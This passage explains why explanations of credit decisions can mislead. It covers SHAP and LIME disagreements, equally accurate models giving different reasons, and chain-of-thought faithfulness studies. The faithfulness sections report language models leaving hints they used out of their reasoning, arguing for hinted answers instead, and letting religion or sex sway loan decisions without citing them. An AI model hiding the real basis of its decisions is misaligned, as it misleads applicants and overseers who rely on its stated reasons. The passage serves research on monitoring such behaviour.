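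SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all these experiments, at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, probably because they describe how the model behaves near the case being explained. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues tested only neural networks, so their figures don't show how often SHAP would mislead someone about a bank's boosted trees. But boosted trees can also learn that having two cards is better than having none or four, and an additive attribution would then mislead the applicant in the same way.

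Experts make this mistake too. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues (2021) concluded from Shapley values close to zero that the corresponding entry criteria had no effect on the measured outcome. That may be true, but a Shapley value near zero does not establish it.

Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then ask the model. To find out whether a fourth card would help, the lender can run the model with four cards. To find out whether a feature has any effect within a distance δ of its present value, a program can try n random values in that range and see whether the output changes. This never produces a false alarm, and its chance of detecting an effect of size ε is

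1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. With L = 1, five runs have a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output within a 5% change in the feature. The number of runs grows exponentially if several features may change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features need about 20,000. A bank's computer could do that in well under a second at a million runs a second.

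### Equally good models, different reasons

A direct test shows how the bank's current model behaves, but the bank could easily have ended up with a different model. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same crime. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), researchers can now list or otherwise represent all the models of some simple types that perform nearly as well as the best one, and on a wide variety of datasets they find many that differ greatly.

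Suppose the bank records both the income on an applicant's payslips and the monthly deposits in her account. The two figures are almost identical for nearly everyone, so a model can use either one or split the weight between them. Three models might explain the same refusal as follows, with negative numbers counting against her:

| Model | Payslip income | Deposits | Time at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
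| A | −0.15 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| B | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| C | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

The three models give almost everyone the same score as each other, so the bank cannot choose between them by testing their accuracy. But the main reason in the letter would be her income under model A, her deposits under model B and her address under model C. Her low earnings count against her just as much in model C as in the others, but their effect is split between two features, neither large enough to come first.

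*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model from a set of equally good ones. It also cites research showing that a counterfactual recommendation derived from one model can fail on another equally valid model.

Boosted-tree models are prone to differ in which features they use because each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree uses income, it removes much of the error that deposits could have corrected, so deposits are less useful to later trees. Training usually involves some random choices, such as which past loans each tree sees, and these can determine which feature is used first.

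Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this into a theorem about collinear features, which are features that are strongly correlated with each other. They consider three properties one might want in a ranking of features by importance:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
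- It is full if it decides the order of every pair, with no ties. (Caraker and colleagues call this "complete".)

No feature ranking can be complete, stable and faithful if training can produce models that put two collinear features in opposite orders. Suppose model A puts income above deposits and model B puts deposits above income. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for model B, but a ranking faithful to model B must put deposits first, which is a contradiction. Putting deposits first leads to the same contradiction with model A. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorem.

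The theorem's importance depends on how often its premise holds. To find out, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random choices in training. They counted a dataset as unstable if any two correlated features swapped places in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

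The paper's introduction overstates the result by describing the 68% as cases in which the "most important feature" changes. A single unstable pair of features was enough to count, even one near the bottom of the ranking. The survey also averaged each feature's importance over many cases, whereas a refusal letter depends on the attributions for one person.

Caraker and colleagues' simulation of loan refusals comes closer to the applicant's situation. It used 10,000 applications with eight features, including five correlated kinds of income such as salary, bonus and overtime. They trained 25 models and compared the main reason each produced for refusing the same person. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, at least one model produced a different main reason, most often because salary and bonus were swapped. The data were artificial and highly correlated by design, so the results show that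 the problem can be severe, not how common it is among real lenders.

Results on real credit data were mixed. In a set of 32,581 loans, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs but no instability, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important than the other. In German credit data, the applicant's type of job and whether they had a telephone swapped places in 40% of comparisons. Because neither was among the most important features, this instability would seldom affect a letter. A bank needs to check its own model to know whether it has a problem.

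The bank cannot avoid the problem by keeping the random choices the same so that training always gives the same result. When Caraker and colleagues kept them the same but trained each model on a different 80% of the data, 45 pairs of features were still unstable, compared with 67 when only the random choices varied. The bank's own data will change in a similar way as new loans come in.

Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging their SHAP values and reporting a tie where the difference between two features is too small to be reliable. In the loan simulation, this gave every refused applicant a stable main reason, with income features tied in about 12% of cases. Some pairs need many more models. To get the order right 95% of the time, the number required is roughly

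M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the average difference between the two attributions and σ is how much that difference varies between models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. If it is 0.15 of σ, the bank needs about 120. For two nearly identical features the difference may be zero, and then no number of models will produce an order, so a tie is the right answer.

Caraker and colleagues present the averaged ranking as a defensible basis for the reasons that American lenders must give, but they leave a flaw unresolved. The ranking averages over models the bank might have trained, although the bank used only one of them to refuse the applicant. If that was model A, the average would list deposits as a reason even though model A did not use them, while Regulation B requires the factors the lender actually considered. It would be safer to take the reasons from the model used for the decision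 and use the other 24 to check whether those reasons are reliable. The average is more useful to the bank's engineers, who may want to know what predicts default in general. The bank could also remove one of the two duplicate features before training, which would reduce accuracy only slightly if they really carry the same information.

Correlation between features can also hide an important reason for a decision. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model that combines several boosted-tree models with a neural network. One of its features was the loan's grade, an internal rating that reflects the applicant's record of past defaults. The grade ranked second by average SHAP value, and the default record ranked sixteenth out of seventeen. A letter based on these attributions would rarely mention past defaults, although they influence the decision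 through the grade. An applicant who read "loan grade" in the letter would not learn that an old default was hurting her application.

### When the tools disagree

The bank's staff can also get different reasons from a single model by using different explanation software. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a rejected loan application where a bankruptcy appeared as a factor for refusal in one explanation and as a factor against it in another.

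Krishna and colleagues then applied six popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to models trained on four datasets. They measured whether the methods chose the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. The methods often disagreed, and they disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 features, than on criminal-justice data, which has seven. They disagreed about as much on neural networks as on simple logistic regression, or more. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top words the same rank.

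For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). Integrated Gradients and a related method, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Part of the disagreement therefore depends on how finely the user divides up the input.

Pratama and Tseng found a similar pattern in their credit model. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but only one of their top three. The feature ranked first by LIME, whether the applicant owned a home outright, was eleventh in the SHAP ranking. The SHAP ranking was based on 100 applicants and the LIME ranking on 50, so the choice of cases may explain some of the difference. Their data seem to be the same 32,581 loans in which Caraker and colleagues found no instability, since the size and feature names match. If so, retraining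 did not change the order of the correlated features in these data, but switching tools changed even the top-ranked features.

The way the bank prepares its data can also change the reasons. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the model fixed but grouped people's exact ages into bands before running the explanation software. The model's verdict changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but depending on the set-up, 45% to 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP attributions with no change of verdict. The effect on LIME was harder to assess because its results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than SHAP's. In four of the six set-ups, banding changed LIME's attribution to age no more than running LIME again did.

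Two tools can disagree without either being wrong. In the credit-card example, SHAP gives three cards a value of +3, while the gradient at that point is −2. The SHAP value compares the applicant with someone who has no cards, while the gradient describes the effect of a small increase in the number of cards. Both are right, but the gradient is more useful to an applicant considering a fourth card. Where the difference comes from random sampling, as it often does with LIME, running the software for longer may remove it.

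When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know. Averaging the tools' results does not resolve such conflicts. Pratama and Tseng tried it in their own system and concluded that when two rankings disagree about the order, their average is an order that neither supports. A bank that can pick a tool after seeing the results could also pick whichever gives the least embarrassing reason, so it should choose the tool and the baseline in advance and record why.

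### What still works

A scorecard avoids most of these difficulties, since anyone can read the effect of having one more credit card from its table. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* argues that very small models perform about as well as complicated ones on most tables of data with unpredictable outcomes, and lending data generally fits that description. If a small model performs as well on the bank's loans, the best remedy is to stop using a model that needs separate software to explain it.

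Scorecards are also subject to the Rashomon effect, since one that uses payslip income and one that uses deposits could be equally accurate. But the bank's staff can see both versions and choose between them for a stated reason, for example that applicants find it easier to check their payslips. With 500 boosted trees, the model may use one measure rather than the other by chance, without anyone noticing that there was an alternative.

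If the bank keeps the complex model, it can still reliably answer narrow questions. "Why was I refused?" has several correct answers, depending on the baseline and the method, but "Would you have accepted me if I owed £5,000 less?" has only one for a given model, and the bank can find it by running the model once with the lower debt. The loan officer can use the same test to see whether a small correction to the applicant's income would reverse the recommendation.

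The regulator should be especially careful with rankings of feature importance. Suppose it wants to know whether the bank's model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race. If postcode is correlated with other features of similar importance, an audit based on its rank could reach a different conclusion each time the bank retrains the model. The regulator would learn more by comparing how often the model refuses good borrowers of each race, and checking how those rates change when the bank trains the model without postcodes. Neither test depends on how an explanation method assigns importance to features.

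Direct tests cover only what somebody thinks to check, so attributions remain useful for suggesting what to test. An engineer can't test every combination of a model's 800 features, but large attributions may suggest where to look. For example, LIME picked out words from message headers in the program that sorted posts about religion. The engineer can then delete the suspicious words, run the model again and see whether its answer changes.

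## Can a language model explain its own answers?

If the bank assesses loan applications with a language model instead of boosted trees, it can ask the model why it refused someone and get a fluent answer within seconds. Many models also write out their working before they decide. An applicant can read either text without knowing anything about baselines or attributions, but it is hard to tell whether the text describes what actually produced the decision.

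### Working, and explanations on request

A language model takes each piece of text it writes back in as input, so a line in its working, or chain of thought, such as "her repayments would take 45% of her income" can influence the decision that follows. An explanation that the bank requests after the decision cannot have influenced it. The model writes that explanation by continuing a text that contains the application and the decision, and it could write a similar one for another lender's decision.

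Developers do not usually train models to describe their own computation accurately, either in the working they write before an answer or in the explanations they give on request. Models first learn to predict text that people wrote, including many justifications that sound reasonable. Developers then often use reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. This makes a style of working more common if it tends to lead to right answers, whether or not it shows how the model reached them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model generates explanations on request in the same way as any other output, without access to the process behind its prediction. Training also favours coherent, helpful text, which makes the explanations plausible. Rewarding accuracy as well would be hard, because developers rarely know the true reasons for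 an answer and so cannot check the explanation against them.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that a network works on many things in parallel, while prose can only follow one line of steps. They cite an experiment in which researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with stored patterns, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method gives the right answer, so nobody could have told from the explanation alone that the model had used a different one.

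### Do requested explanations match what the model does?

Someone who reads an accurate explanation of a model's answer should get better at predicting what the model will do in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test 18 models on seven datasets. Each model read a short profile, gave a verdict (such as whether a patient had heart disease) and explained it. Five other language models then predicted that model's verdict on another real case that differed in at most two features. They did this for 7,000 pairs of cases, once without the explanation and once with it.

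The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, they gain 10 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because a model that gives different verdicts on the same case cannot be fully predictable. But for one model that Mayne and colleagues examined, predictors with perfect knowledge of its usual verdicts would have scored 78%, while predictors given its explanations scored 36%.

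They also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. In every family, the model's own explanations scored higher, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The Claude 4.5 models' own explanations, for example, scored 30.2%, and the substitutes scored 28.0%. A model's explanation of its own answer therefore contains a little information that another model's explanation lacks, but most of its value comes from reasons that another capable model could also give.

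Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Explanations of such dilemmas scored only 6% on average, compared with 43% for diabetes diagnoses, so a bank could not assume that a good average in another field would hold for its loan decisions.

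*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) had language models assess real American mortgage applications and give reason codes for refusals. The models did not see the applicants' race. Some of them, most clearly Mistral's, approved applications from minority neighbourhoods about as often as others, but gave more reasons, and different ones, when refusing applicants from those neighbourhoods. A regulator who compared only approval rates would miss such differences. Telling the models to avoid bias made them more likely to give applicants from minority neighbourhoods the reason "Other", which is hard to contest and is unlikely to satisfy the American rule that reasons must be specific.

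Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to check. If the explanation cites repayments that would take 45% of the applicant's income, the loan officer can check that figure against the file and decide whether it justifies a refusal, even if it did not affect the model's verdict. The explanation is less useful to the applicant, who needs to know what would have changed the verdict.

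### The hint test

The best-known test of a chain of thought checks whether it mentions a hint that the researcher added to the question. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, and the model answers, say, A. The researcher then asks the question again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change. A judge, usually another language model, reads the new chain of thought and decides whether it gives the hint as a reason. The faithfulness score is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought does so.

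In April 2025, Anthropic published the result that made the test famous. Its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omission. They often argued for the hinted answer instead. When the hint claimed that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, or made a similar claim, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%.

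In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Training it to rely more on its working for difficult maths and coding problems raised its score on the ordinary hint test, but the score levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

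A model that switches to a correct hinted answer might have switched without the hint. In a METR test without hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 198 hard science questions twice, and of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong, then gets 60 of them right when given a correct hint. Its chain of thought mentions the hint in 20 of those 60, which gives a score of 33%. But if 30 answers would have become right anyway, the hint caused only 30 of the changes, and the fair score is 67%. Anthropic's April study corrected for guessing but assumed that a guess was equally likely to land on any option. A model that has ruled out two of the four options will guess right more often than that.

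*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that whether the hint is mentioned may also be the wrong thing to measure. A chain of thought can contain sound reasoning that led to the answer but leave out the hint that prompted it. It can also reach the answer by other means and then mention the hint in a final check, which a keyword search would wrongly count as disclosure.

### What happened when others repeated it

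Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the model's family and training predicted them better than its size did. A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but it may also be missing because answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a customer who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

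A larger replication in 2026 covered thirty models, including ten of Anthropic's. Anthropic had written in several system cards that its newer models hardly used the hints any more, which left too few cases to score. In the replication, every model still followed some hints. Newer Claude models followed them less often than the older ones in the April 2025 study, but much more often than the system cards suggested, especially when the hint was correct.

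All thirty models were more likely to disclose a wrong hint than a correct one. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 after the researchers removed questions that the model sometimes got right without help. One plausible reason is that a model can argue well for a correct answer without mentioning the hint, whereas there may be no good argument for a wrong answer. If so, a chain of thought is least likely to reveal an outside influence when the answer looks right and nobody has a reason to investigate. The figures for correct hints are less certain because these hints count only on questions the model first got wrong, and most models had just a few dozen such questions in the easier of the two question sets.

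The original figures for DeepSeek R1 did not replicate. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had reported, and nobody has explained why. Its chains of thought also seemed much more faithful, which may be due to the judge. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, it found far more disclosure than the older Claude 3 Opus did in the same texts, and the older judge's score was close to Anthropic's published one. Young had a similar experience, with three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases giving overall scores up to 12.9 points apart. It makes little sense, then, to compare one company's 40% with another's 60% unless the same judge scored both. (An AI system ran most of the thirty-model replication to human designs, and the researcher in charge was about 85% confident that all of its basic conclusions were accurate.)

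Many newer models show users only a summary of their reasoning. In the replication, this applied to all the GPT and Gemini models and to Anthropic's newest, so the judge had to score the summary. If a summary leaves out a hint that the full reasoning mentioned, the model will look less faithful than it is. Even if research established that a model's full chain of thought was reliable, a bank's auditors who saw only the summary would still need to know that it was faithful to the full version.

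### Influences that nobody planted

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide on up to 2,500 invented loan applications containing details that should not matter, such as the applicant's religion or the tone of the letter. For each detail, another language model wrote two versions of the application that differed only in that detail. If the detail has no effect, then when a model decides differently on the two versions, it should favour each about equally often. The researchers looked for details that clearly shifted decisions towards one version, but that the models cited as a reason in their chain of thought in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

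In one published example, adding a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, although the applicant's finances were identical in both versions. In its chain of thought, the model described the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern when it refused the application, and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved it. A single pair like this could be chance, since a model may give different verdicts on the same application. Across 2,500 applications, however, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. Five of the seven models favoured women without citing sex, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone.

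A refused applicant who read this chain of thought would conclude that her debts were too high. Even if every figure in it were correct, she would not know that the model had approved someone with the same figures. A model can also mention an influence without disclosing that it affected the decision. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast referred to applicants' backgrounds far more than the other models did, but sometimes only to call them irrelevant to the decision, which Arcuschin and colleagues still counted as a mention. The bank can look for such influences with the same kind of direct test that works for boosted trees.

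### Which steps of the working matter?

The hint test gives one verdict on a whole chain of thought. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, published in September, measured the importance of each step by resampling. They stopped a model partway through its working, let it continue from that point 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as it had originally. They then did the same from a point one step later. The importance of a step is the difference:

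importance = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing from just before it)

In one geometry problem, the model checked its work twice, first for an error in the problem setup and later for an error in the coordinates of point A. The two checks look equally important in the written reasoning. The first had no effect on the chance that the model would give its final answer, while the second found a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

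With 50 samples, an estimate near 52% has a standard error of about seven points, so a jump of 42 points is far too large to be noise. Smaller differences are harder to judge, and many will occur by chance in a chain of several hundred steps. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting shifts across the whole chain, and called a step consequential only if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the chance of the answer by more than ten points. They tested small Qwen3 models, mostly on 180 maths questions with ten responses to each. In the smallest model, about 2% of steps were consequential with its extended "thinking" mode off, and fewer with it on.

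They then asked language models to pick out these steps from the text alone. Even a perfect judge could not have scored full marks, because the resampled estimates are uncertain, so the researchers worked out a realistic maximum. The best judge without special training reached about a ninth of that maximum, or a sixth on a separate set of questions. Models trained for the task reached about half the maximum when the original answer was wrong, but only 10 to 20% when it was right. In wrong answers, more than half of the steps that the stronger trained judges rated in the top 0.5% were consequential, compared with 8 to 16% in right ones. Wrong answers may be easier partly because the decisive step is often the last one, where the model suddenly states a result.

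A step can score zero even if the argument needs it. If the model would work out the same subtotal from any starting point, writing it down does not change the chance of the final answer. The method finds the steps that settled an outcome that was still open. Du and colleagues also used it on 100 moral disputes, with and without a cue that suggested a verdict. The share of responses with at least one consequential step was 58% without the cue and 15% with it. In most cases with the cue, then, the verdict was already settled and the written reasoning made little difference, even if it mentioned the cue.

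Resampling takes too much computation for routine use. A chain of 300 steps needs about 15,000 continuations, and the bank would have to repeat this for every applicant. The bank would also need access to the full chain of thought and a way to restart the model from any point in it, which a company that shows only summaries does not provide.

### Can the working be informative without being faithful?

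Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless somebody has verified it. They set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. In the loan example, the sentence about debts must matter, so that reversing it could change the verdict. The verdict must depend on the stated reasons, not on hidden ones. The text must include every critical factor. They treat the fourth condition, sound reasoning, as desirable more than strictly required, since a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

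Models fail to meet these conditions even on simple math problems. A model may write in its chain of thought that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value of 13 a few lines later without acknowledging the error. The final answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the written steps. Barez and colleagues worry that their field ignores such cases. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and in 21.7% of them the method or the safety argument relied on the text accurately describing the model's computation. Among 35 medical papers, the share was 40%.

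METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* replies that this standard is stricter than most purposes require. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. A person's rough notes don't fully record their thinking, but they have to include any calculation the person couldn't do in their head. The original hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down, so their absence from the chain of thought proved little.

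To test this, METR made hints that the models had to work out before using. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard maths problems whose answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses very unlikely. In 21,272 runs with hints of this kind, it found only three in which the chain of thought may have left out both the main steps and any mention of the hint. A second language model, which saw the chain of thought but not the hint, correctly identified 99.3% of the cases where the model had used a hint and 96.2% of the cases where there was no hint.

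The result depends on what METR counts as faithful. A chain of thought passed if it showed every major step, even if it gave a false source for the numbers, such as a dream. When METR required the text to acknowledge the hint, as Anthropic had, the models were unreliable even on the complex hints. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the hints, since by default Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

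An independent experiment also suggests that a model's written reasoning affects its answer more on harder problems. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. If the written step determines what follows, the final answer should now be wrong. Gemma 2, a small Google model, gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning. The kinds of error differed between these tests, so Jia and Mu also compared only wrong numbers, which led to a wrong answer about 16 times as often in hard arithmetic as in school maths. The pattern was weaker in a model trained specifically for reasoning, which corrected or bypassed more of the errors.

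METR and Barez and colleagues disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. METR warns against taking a chain of thought at face value, and Barez and colleagues want people to keep using it for communication and monitoring. The practical question is whether the model needs the working to reach its decision. METR makes an exception for simple judgements, such as when a model takes a protected characteristic into account while screening résumés. Refusing a loan based on a one-page profile is the same kind of judgement, and the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested behaved as METR's exception predicts. If the bank made the model calculate what the applicant could afford each month, the working would probably show the calculation accurately. But influences that never appear in the text could still affect the step from that figure to a refusal.

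### Systems of several agents

Some organisations now divide such a task among several agents, which are language models that can use software tools and pass work to one another. At the bank, one agent might read the payslips, another fetch the credit report, a third assess the application and a fourth write the letter. If each agent makes 25 calls to a model or a tool and every call produces a page of text, the record for one applicant is 100 pages long.

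A faithful chain of thought from the third agent may not help in such a system. If the second agent fetched the report of someone with the same name as the applicant, the third would refuse her because of debts she does not have, and its chain of thought would accurately give those debts as the reason. Only a record of what the second agent requested and received would reveal the error in that earlier call. Jia and Mu think errors like the ones they inserted could occur in practice when agents read one another's output, since a model then continues from a wrong step it did not write.

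In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who build and use multi-agent systems about what transparency meant to them. Several wanted an audit log that would let them retrace the exchanges between agents step by step. One developer wanted to see what information each agent had when it made a decision, because errors could arise there. For another, transparency meant showing what information an agent had fetched, how it had picked its tool, and why it did each.

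A log is much more reliable for answering the first half of each of those last two questions than the second. Ordinary software can record that an agent called the credit agency at 10.04 with a particular name and date of birth. The reason the agent gives for the call is again text from a language model, with all the weaknesses of a chain of thought. In the namesake case the bank would be lucky, because the name and date of birth are enough to find the mistake.

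Participants also wanted the record in different forms. Developers wanted every detail so they could isolate a fault. For ordinary users, some participants suggested a short summary and a plain statement of what the system cannot do, while others suggested showing the agents' messages as a group chat or flow chart. Those concerned with compliance wanted to trace how the system had used people's data. Naik and colleagues note that these needs can conflict, since a full log would overwhelm most users and a summary may leave out what an auditor needs. The study is small, covers one company, and records what builders want without testing whether any of it helps them find errors.

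One developer observed that people usually start to think about transparency when something goes wrong. Another described the catch-22 of the title, in which customers need transparency to trust a system in the long run, but first want proof that it works and ask how it works only once they depend on it. If the bank starts keeping full logs only after the first complaint, it cannot recover the records of earlier refusals by running the agents again, because they may fetch different documents and exchange different messages the second time.

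## What can be learned by looking inside a neural network?

A log of the agents' messages leaves out what happens inside each model, but the computer running the model can record that too. Researchers can read two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the parameters learned during training, and they are the same for every applicant. Activations are the values that the network's units, or neurons, take while the model processes a particular text. Both are exact, and neither depends on the model's description of itself.

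A network with 32 layers of 14,000 neurons produces about 450 million activations when it processes an application of 1,000 text fragments. A complete record of these activations would not explain the network's verdict. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers understand the arithmetic of each neuron exactly, but not why that arithmetic results in the behaviour they see. To explain the verdict, they have to work out which concepts the activations represent, such as "this person has just moved", and which of those concepts affected the verdict. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability.

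### More concepts than neurons

Interpreting a network is harder because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers suspected that the cause was "superposition", in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

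Two neurons can hold three concepts this way. Treat the two activations as coordinates in a plane, and point the three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text is in French | 1 | 0 |
| Text mentions debt | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Text mentions a house move | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To measure how active a concept is, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that concept's row and adds the results. If only "French" is active, the neurons are at 1 and 0, so the reading is 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. A unit that turns negative numbers into zero then removes the two false readings.

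If French and debt are both active, each reads only 0.5. If all three concepts are active, they cancel out and every reading is zero, as if the text contained none of them. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts seldom occur together. This is true of most concepts, since few texts are about both Korean grammar and mortgage arrears. Larger networks have room for many more directions, with a little interference between them. But neuron 1 responds to French, debt and house moves, so anyone who looks at it alone can't tell which of them the text contained.

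### Learning a dictionary of concepts

Bricken and colleagues tried to recover the hidden directions with a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes in the activations and assigns a strength of zero or more to each direction in a dictionary. It then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts the dictionary to bring this sum close to the original activations, and penalizes the total of the strengths so that only a few directions are active at once.

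In the example of three concepts, the two neurons are at 0.5 and 0.87 when French and debt are both active. Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 produce this state, but so do 2, 2 and 1, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. The penalty is needed to make the software choose the first set.

Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 8 billion sets of activations from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries, and the researchers studied one with 4,096 in detail. They argued that a typical entry was interpretable. Anthropic later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Training rewards a dictionary only for reconstructing the activations accurately from few entries, so a person or another model has to name each entry afterwards by looking for what the texts that activate it have in common. The name may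 describe something that often occurs alongside the real trigger.

A dictionary also misses part of the computation. Researchers can measure how much by replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and letting the model continue running. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting even one of the best dictionaries of the time usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed that the loss was real but said it was difficult to convert into computing power. Later dictionaries may lose less, but if the missing part includes whatever decided the applicant's case, the dictionary cannot reveal it.

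### Tracing a concept and then changing it

A dictionary lists the concepts that were active, but many of them will have had no effect on the answer. To find the ones that affected it, researchers calculate how much each active concept contributed to later concepts and to the output. They discard the small contributions and draw the rest as a graph. Anthropic used this method to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

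*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses another of Anthropic's examples. Anthropic's researchers asked the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to the graph, a "Texas" concept became active before the model answered "Austin". The concept's role was still only a hypothesis, since the model might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas concept with a California one, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state to find the capital, because replacing a concept that played no part would have left the answer unchanged.

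To draw the graph, the researchers had to train a substitute network that imitates the original but has readable parts. The graph describes the substitute, so it is accurate for the original only to the extent that the two compute things in the same way. Changing a concept is a better test because the effect appears in the original model's answer. Each graph also takes a lot of human effort, while a production model may answer billions of prompts a day.

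In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced contributions through the model's own neurons instead of the substitute. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a grammar test. For questions like the one about Dallas, they found small groups of neurons that carried out single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the answer by adjusting them. However, controlling one grammatical choice is a much narrower result than explaining a whole answer, and most of the network's activity lies outside such a circuit.

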